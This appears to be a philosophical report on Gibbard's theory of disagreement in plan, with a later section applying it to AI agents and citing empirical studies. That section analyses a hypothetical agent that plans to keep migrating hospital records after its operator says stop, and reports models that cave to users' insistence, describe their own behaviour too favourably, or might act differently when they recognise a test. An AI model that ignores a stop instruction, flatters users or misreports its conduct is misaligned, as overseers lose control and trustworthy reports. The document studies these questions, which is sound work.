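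His formal version has two people, two acts and an event E that may or may not happen. Act *a* leads to outcome *c* if E happens and to *c′* if it doesn't, and act *b* does the reverse. If P is the probability that a person gives to E, and U measures how much she values an outcome, then her expected gain from choosing *a* instead of *b* comes to

(2P − 1) × (U(*c*) − U(*c′*)).

Both factors are positive for someone who thinks E likely and prefers *c*, and both are negative for someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers *c′*. The product is positive in each case, so both people prefer *a*. But once they learn whether E will happen, they will want different acts, whatever the answer. Mongin shows that on the standard theory of rational choice such cases are very common, since they arise whenever two people differ at all in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.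 The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

On Gibbard's account, the two groups agree that their country ought to build the bridge, but they disagree in plan. The first group would build it if a flood of goods were coming, and the second would not. Learning the facts would end the dispute between the two senators with the same hyperplan, but it may end the agreement between these two groups. This suggests that shared reasons matter because they let an agreement extend to new cases. Two groups that only have to vote on one bridge don't need shared reasons. Mongin allows that a unanimous vote may make a decision legitimate even when the voters' preferences don't justify it.

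Agreement can be insecure even among people who have the same aims and reason in the same way, as another of Mongin's examples shows. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn was even or odd, counting zero as even. Suppose both drew white. Each thinks that the other probably drew black, so each says "odd". Both reason correctly from what they know, but both are wrong. If each now hears the other's answer, each can work out that the other drew white too, and both will switch to "even", so finding out that they agree on "odd" ends their agreement on it.

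Their contingency plans never change, though. Both have planned all along to say "odd" if they have drawn white and know nothing more, and to say "even" if they know both balls were white. Gibbard makes this point about Holmes, who thinks he ought to pack and then learns that it is too late to catch the train. Holmes no longer thinks he ought to pack, but only his information has changed, not his hyperplans. So if two people share a complete contingency plan that takes account of what the agent knows, learning more facts can't by itself make them disagree in plan.

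A complete plan would also reveal most differences in reasons. If you keep promises because you value trust and I keep them because I fear God, we will probably plan differently for a case where breaking a promise would harm nobody's trust. A few differences in reasons might never affect what either of us would do. But in the Tanner Lectures, Gibbard treats deciding what to weigh and how to weigh it as part of planning, so he can count these as differences in plan too.

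Real people's plans are incomplete, and they can change for reasons other than new information. Gibbard's two fathers might agree in advance that whoever is on the bank will save as many children as he can. A father who knows exactly what he agreed to may still be unable to let his own child drown. We could discount such changes by asking what people would plan in ideal conditions, which Gibbard suggests might include full and vivid information and an alert, engaged and dispassionate frame of mind. But on his view, to call conditions ideal is to plan to trust the judgments one would make in them. The fathers may disagree about whether a dispassionate frame of mind is right for this decision, and they would then disagree about which of their plans to count.

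### Why nobody thinks "steal" means "give"

Expressivists often say that moral disagreement is deep and lasting because moral judgments express plans, and people can plan in many different ways. In *Convergence in Plan*, Schroeder (2018; published in 2022 in the same volume as Gibbard's reply to critics) argues that this explanation is hard to combine with another of Gibbard's views, defended in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), that judgments about what words mean are normative too. On this view, to think that a word has a certain meaning is, roughly, to plan how to use it. If plans explained why people disagree so much about morality, we should expect them to disagree just as much about meaning. People do disagree about the meaning of a few words, such as "ought", but nobody thinks that "steal" means to give a gift.

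So an expressivist has to explain why plans converge in some areas, and Schroeder distinguishes three kinds of explanation by their strength. "High-octane" explanations apply to claims that every rational person who understands the words is committed to accepting, or at least to not denying, such as basic principles of logic. The claim that "steal" doesn't mean to give a gift is not like this, because people could have used the word differently. "Low-octane" explanations appeal to causes such as evolution or culture. They may explain why people have nearly always thought that they owe more to those nearby than to those far away. But learning the cause doesn't make that view more convincing, whereas the claim about "steal" is compelling to anyone who has heard people use the word.

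Schroeder therefore looks for a "medium-octane" explanation, which he models on tic-tac-toe. Players all want to avoid losing, and they converge on a few strategies because they can easily see that the others do worse. That goal still leaves some choices open. Schroeder's example is the second player's first move, but the first player's opening is a better example, because a careless reply to a corner opening loses. Similarly, anyone who wants other people to understand her will soon stop using "steal" to mean "give". Where existing usage doesn't settle how to apply a word to a new case, several plans may work equally well. Before modern chemistry, for example, usage may not have settled whether "water" would apply to a different substance that looked and tasted the same.

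This explanation fits the cases of agreement and clash above. If you and I use a word differently, we both fail to make ourselves understood, so we both have a reason to settle on the same use. The nurses have no such reason and can go on disagreeing about Christmas indefinitely. The sisters do get in each other's way, but each would rather win than match the other.

In his reply, Gibbard accepts that people converge more on meanings than on morals, and says that he too would look for a medium-octane explanation based on communication. But he doubts that he can give one without going in a circle. Suppose he tells you "I robbed a bank yesterday", and you think "Gibbard robbed a bank". If those words, in the language you think in, mean that he made an ordinary withdrawal, he hasn't communicated with you. Whether communication succeeds therefore depends on what words mean, so it is hard to see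 how its success could explain meaning. Gibbard writes that he is "stymied" and asks for help. Identifying success from what people do, as when someone asks for salt and gets it, depends on knowing that she wanted salt, and Gibbard could ask what gives her thought that content.

The circle is a problem for explaining what meaning is. It seems less of a problem for explaining why people's plans converge, since speakers can notice that they keep getting pepper without having a theory of meaning. If so, Schroeder's argument counts against the claim that plans alone explain why moral disagreement is so widespread, but not against Gibbard's account of disagreement itself. Plans may explain how people can still disagree after they agree on the facts, but how often they do will depend on what they want and whether they need each other's cooperation to get it.

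The contrast between morality and meaning may also be smaller than it looks. Schroeder notes that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to torture people for fun, and Gibbard's Tanner Lectures mention a driver who is late for work and must either stop or kill a child. Nobody debates what the driver ought to do. Countless moral questions are this easy, but people seldom mention them, just as they seldom mention the countless absurd suggestions about what "steal" means. Comparing how much people agree in the two areas would require a way to count the easy questions, and the doctors' 990 cases show how much the result would depend on the method.

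## 2024 to 2026: conflicts of values between people and AI systems

Gibbard's planners are all people. Companies now deploy AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent sometimes has to choose between finishing a task and following an instruction it has just received. When a person objects to its choice, the two may disagree in plan or conflict in some other way. Nobody seems to have applied Gibbard's account to AI systems, so what follows is this report's own application.

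To apply this account to AI systems, we have to say what counts as an agent having a plan. A functionalist can say that an agent has a plan if some state in it plays the role a plan plays in a person, which is mainly to settle what the person does when the circumstances arise. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that a machine that makes moral judgments must also step back from any goal it has and ask whether pursuing that goal is right. A system that only predicts human verdicts doesn't do this. So an agent could have plans that conflict with ours and still make no moral judgments in Sparks's sense.

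### An agent told to stop

Suppose Priya, who runs a hospital's computer systems, has set an agent to move the appointment records into a new database. After six hours, with nine-tenths of the records moved, she tells it to stop. The agent judges the task worth finishing. This description fits several different conflicts:

| Conflict over | What Priya and the agent think | Same plan for the agent's position? |
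| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | The agent believes that stopping now will lose appointments. Priya knows there is a full backup. Both would finish without a backup and stop with one. | Yes |
| Interests | The agent has a deadline to meet, and Priya needs the server. Both think the agent should ask for more time and then accept her answer. | Yes |
| What the agent is to do | Both know about the backup. Priya thinks an agent should stop when told. The agent plans to finish anyway. | No |
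| Nothing, only a difference of role | The agent attends to the records and Priya to the whole hospital. Both think this is the right division of work, and that her word settles when to stop. | Yes |

Only the conflict over what the agent is to do is a disagreement in plan about the agent's position. In all four rows, the agent can judge the task worth finishing, because that judgment isn't yet a plan to continue after Priya has said stop. An employee can likewise think a project worthwhile and stop working on it when the manager asks.

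An agent that carries on might also have planned to stop and failed to do so, like Scanlon's man who dreads ringing his doctor. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate such failures from wrong beliefs and wrong preferences. They had one model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about the grid from its internal activity and its preferences from the moves it chose. For each move they then computed

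gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made),

using the model's own estimated beliefs and preferences, not the true state of the grid. Over 3,194 decisions the mean gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

These cases suggest that an agent can have the information it needs and still not act on it. The average gap is weaker evidence because the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in estimating what the model preferred.

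### Planning to be an AI agent

To disagree with the agent in Gibbard's sense, Priya needs a plan for what to do if she were the agent, in exactly its situation. As with the thirsty man on the fast day, her plan may depend on whether the situation includes the agent's goals. Suppose training has left the agent with an overriding goal of finishing whatever it starts. If Priya takes this goal as given and plans to act on it, she will also plan to finish, and she and the agent will no longer disagree. That can't be right, because it implies that the more firmly an agent is set on the wrong thing, the less she disagrees with it.

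Gibbard can avoid this as he did with the torturer. Priya can plan to stop even in the case where she is a system whose strongest goal is to finish. If she does, she still disagrees with the agent.

Priya still has to plan for being a piece of software, whether or not she counts its goals. Ridge had doubts about planning to be a country, partly because there is nothing it is like to be one, and people dispute whether there is anything it is like to be an AI agent. But Priya can judge that the agent ought to stop without settling that dispute, so a theory that makes her judgment depend on the answer looks wrong. The agent is at least an easier case than a country, because it receives a message and chooses its next step, and Priya can say which step she would choose.

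Developers can also ask what goals an agent should have, because they choose how to train it, an option people rarely have with one another. They can answer without imagining that they are software, but their answer is a plan for their own position. A developer's plan to train agents that stop and an agent's plan to finish are plans for different circumstances, so on Gibbard's account they don't conflict.

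### Whose conduct each plan covers

Priya may plan to stop if she is the agent, but Ayars and Núñez would object that her plan and the agent's each cover only the planner's own conduct. Priya and the agent also clash in practice, because she wants the server it is using, but such a clash is no more a disagreement than the badminton players' rivalry was.

Ayars's repair fits this case better than it fits gossip about Mary. Priya has decided for the agent that it stop, and giving an instruction is an ordinary way to pass on such a decision. The agent has decided to go on, so the two decisions have the same subject, the agent's conduct. On Bernard's version, the function of Priya's decision is to produce an intention to stop in the agent, and engineers have built a channel for that purpose. The account requires the agent to have something like intentions. It is also less convincing when a stranger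 reads about the case a week later and thinks that the agent should have stopped.

Two other repairs assume less about the agent's mental states. For Finlay, Priya and the agent disagree if she prefers that it stop, it prefers to go on, and each expresses that preference in saying what the agent ought to do. Ridge would ask what each would candidly advise, and one could find out the agent's advice by asking it what another agent in its place should do. The answer is useful only if the agent is candid, and there is reason to doubt that models' statements about conduct match their behavior.

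The theory of shared projects may apply to Priya and the agent, who have been working on the same records all day, but Bex-Priestley and Shemmer also require the parties to share standards that give one of them reason to change. Priya's change of mind gives the agent a reason to stop if their project is to do what she wants with the records, but not if it is just to move them. Six hours of smooth cooperation is consistent with either project, so she can't assume that they share the one she has in mind.

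If Priya and the agent share no project, this theory implies that they merely differ. Her practical problem is just as serious, but she can't expect to give the agent a reason it will recognise, so she has to cut off its access to the database or get the developer to retrain it.

### What a preference model leaves out

Engineers usually model conflicts of this kind with preferences, not plans. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the assumptions behind this practice. It treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and it treats maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality. An AI system that serves one person should then satisfy her preferences, and a system that serves many should satisfy some aggregate of theirs. In the commonest model of choice, the probability that someone chooses an option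 c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose β is 1, and stopping is worth 2 to Priya and finishing 0. She will then choose to stop about 88 per cent of the time. Somebody who watched enough of her choices could work backwards to the difference in utility.

If the agent's utilities are the reverse of Priya's, the model records that they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders. It would record the same thing if they had competing interests but agreed completely about what each should do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) raises a similar problem about groups of people. One community may rank free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because it puts dignity and safety first. A preference model includes the rankings but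 not the reasons, so a dispute that people could argue about looks like a difference in taste.

A defender of preference models could reply that preferences can be about anything, including what to do if one is the agent. A model with such preferences could separate competing interests from disagreement about conduct, but it would be borrowing Gibbard's contingency plans, and nobody can observe what Priya chooses when she is the agent. Preference models have advantages for engineers because they represent how much someone cares, handle uncertainty easily, and can use people's choices as data. A hyperplan only permits or forbids, so it can't represent the view that stopping is slightly better.

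Preferences also change, as when Priya wanted the job finished this morning but now wants it stopped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what matching a person's preferences means. They propose that developers align a system with norms for its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those norms. This is close to asking people to agree on a contingency plan for the assistant's position. People who want very different things from an assistant could still agree on that plan, as the prosecutor and the defence lawyer agree on how each should behave.

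### The same dilemmas for many models

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how far twelve models from four companies agree when a request forces a choice between two values. The researchers generated more than 300,000 such requests, including one for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. They had another model score how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Even OpenAI's five models, which share one published set of rules, diverged widely on 26,295 of the requests that remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

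In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave 14 models 4,335 tasks, each with a hidden conflict between two values, in simulated workplaces and other settings, and scored what the models did. The models' priorities were very similar. In one inventory of everyday values, for example, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14 models, and family loyalty ranked in the top two for ten.

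The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues averaged over many tasks, while Zhang and colleagues looked for the requests that divide models most. Zhang's figures therefore don't show how often models disagree on ordinary requests. Like the two doctors, models can have similar priorities overall and still disagree in the cases where it matters.

Unlike the previous two studies, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. It used 500 short moral questions, such as whether an excuse for breaking a commitment is reasonable. Seven models answered each question, as did three people from a pool of five. The best three models matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

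On many of the questions, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list, such as harm, honesty or respect. For everyday moral wrongs, the overlap between a person's reasons and a model's was 0.35, on a scale from 0 (no reasons in common) to 1 (identical reasons). The overlap between two people was only 0.42, while the leading models overlapped with one another at 0.69. Machidon and colleagues conclude that people and models can reach the same verdict on different moral grounds, as the voters who all wanted Mongin's bridge did. But it isn't clear that a model's reasons are much further from a given person's than another person's would be. It is clearer that the models are more alike than people are, which matters if one model, or several similar ones, makes decisions that many different people used to make.

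High average agreement between people and models can also hide disagreement in contested cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models choose between transplant patients. In several of the cases that divided people, most models preferred the patient that only a minority of people preferred.

These human comparisons avoid one of the difficulties in the case of Priya and the agent. When a person and a model both judge how a doctor should allocate a kidney, the position in question is the doctor's, so the person doesn't have to plan for being an AI, though the model would have to plan for being a human.

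### What models say and what they do

A model's answer on a questionnaire shows what it plans to do only if it would act on that answer. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same value conflicts, both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and each model's priorities differed between the two. Priorities also changed with the software that connects a model to its tools. So when Priya asks what the agent plans to do, she should ask about the whole system, not only the language model inside it.

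Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences affect the quality of their work. Seven models chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 per cent of the rest. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

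Adding a direct appeal for more effort to the prompt produced better work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models had been capable of better work. They also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so consequences sometimes affect what they write. But if the orderly rankings were plans at all, they seem to have been plans for answering questions about outcomes rather than for bringing those outcomes about.

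*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives Priya reason not to rely on the agent's answer if she asks it in advance whether it would stop. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve model set-ups how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but the same models did slightly better, at 0.28, when asked about capable AI agents in general. The measured behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53, though it had no predictive value in one of the tests of agents with tools. Models also described themselves too favourably, reporting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

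### Agreement under pressure

A model may also agree with a person only because the person insists. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 two-step conversations in which a user asks for guidance while voicing a contestable view, then insists on that view without giving a new reason. In one, the user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the replies.

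| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of revisions that rested on a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Share of revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

When annotators couldn't tell whether a revision had a good basis, they coded it as giving in, so the share with a good basis may be somewhat higher than reported. The user's view was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a fault in those cases. Both models are also old. But they gave way most in conversations about personal relationships and work, where there was no fact to check and disagreements are most likely to be about what to do.

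An assistant that adopts whatever plan a user presses on it can't show the user that the plan is bad, which is a problem for Gibbard's argument that planners benefit from thinking together. Its agreement also doesn't show that it shares the user's plan, since it may agree just as readily with the next user, who plans the opposite.

### 3,000 cases without a divergence

The hospital could ignore what the agent says and test what it does. Suppose testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the agent's ordinary work, independently of one another, and in every case it does what the staff think it should. If it diverged from them at a rate p, the chance of seeing no divergence would be

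(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If the true rate p were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no divergence would be about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one would be more than 95 per cent, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. The result doesn't show that the agent and the staff have the same plan, because an agent that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still diverge from them up to about 100 times.

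The limit also holds only for the mix of cases that the testers sampled. If somebody tells the agent to stop in one case out of 1,000, the sample will contain about three such cases. Three successes are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an agent that ignores up to 63 per cent of instructions to stop. To bring that figure below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 such cases. Even then, an agent that could recognise a test might behave differently in real use.

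Rewordings of the same dilemma aren't independent cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) covers 129,156 judgments by four models on varied versions of the same dilemmas. For 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under superficial changes in wording but flipped when the point of view changed. Testers who varied only the wording would have thought those verdicts stable. The flips also cast doubt on whether the models had a settled plan for these dilemmas, because a plan for being in someone's exact position shouldn't depend on who tells the story.

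### Stopping while disagreeing

The large AI companies publish rules for what a model should do when it disagrees with the people it works for. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company allows a model to voice disagreement and to decline to take part in what it considers seriously wrong, but asks it not to resist through deception, sabotage, or attempts to escape shutdown or retraining. OpenAI tells its models in its Model Spec not to pursue goals of their own, such as evading shutdown.

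An agent that followed rules like Anthropic's could still disagree with Priya. It could think that she ought to let the job finish, tell her so, and stop:

| Position | Priya's plan | The agent's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priya's, when she decides whether to end the job | End it | Let it finish |
| The agent's, once she has told it to stop | Stop | Stop, and say that it would have gone on |

Priya and the agent disagree about what to do in Priya's position, but they share a contingency plan for being an agent whose supervisor seems to be making a mistake. Gibbard's account easily represents both the disagreement and the shared plan, whereas a model that records only how they rank the two outcomes would show only the conflict. If the agent is right about the records, following the shared plan means the hospital loses something that a less obedient agent would have saved. Priya may accept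 that risk because she can't tell in advance which of the agent's objections are sound.

Two parties can accept the same written rule and still plan differently. Priya and the agent may differ over whether to finish writing the half-copied record, or whether a message from her deputy counts. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full text of OpenAI's rules and asked whether particular responses complied. Any two models gave the same answer only about 70 per cent of the time.

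People also disagree among themselves about what the rule should be. The hospital's patients might want an agent to finish anything that protects their appointments, whatever Priya says. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that if nobody can show which rule is correct, a developer can't justify imposing one on the grounds that it is correct. Democratic proposals try to justify the choice politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough by itself and suggest combining it with expert judgment and safeguards against monopoly. Patients and staff who have different plans for what to do in the agent's position might still share a plan for choosing the rule, but they could disagree about that too, for instance over whether the patients should have a vote.
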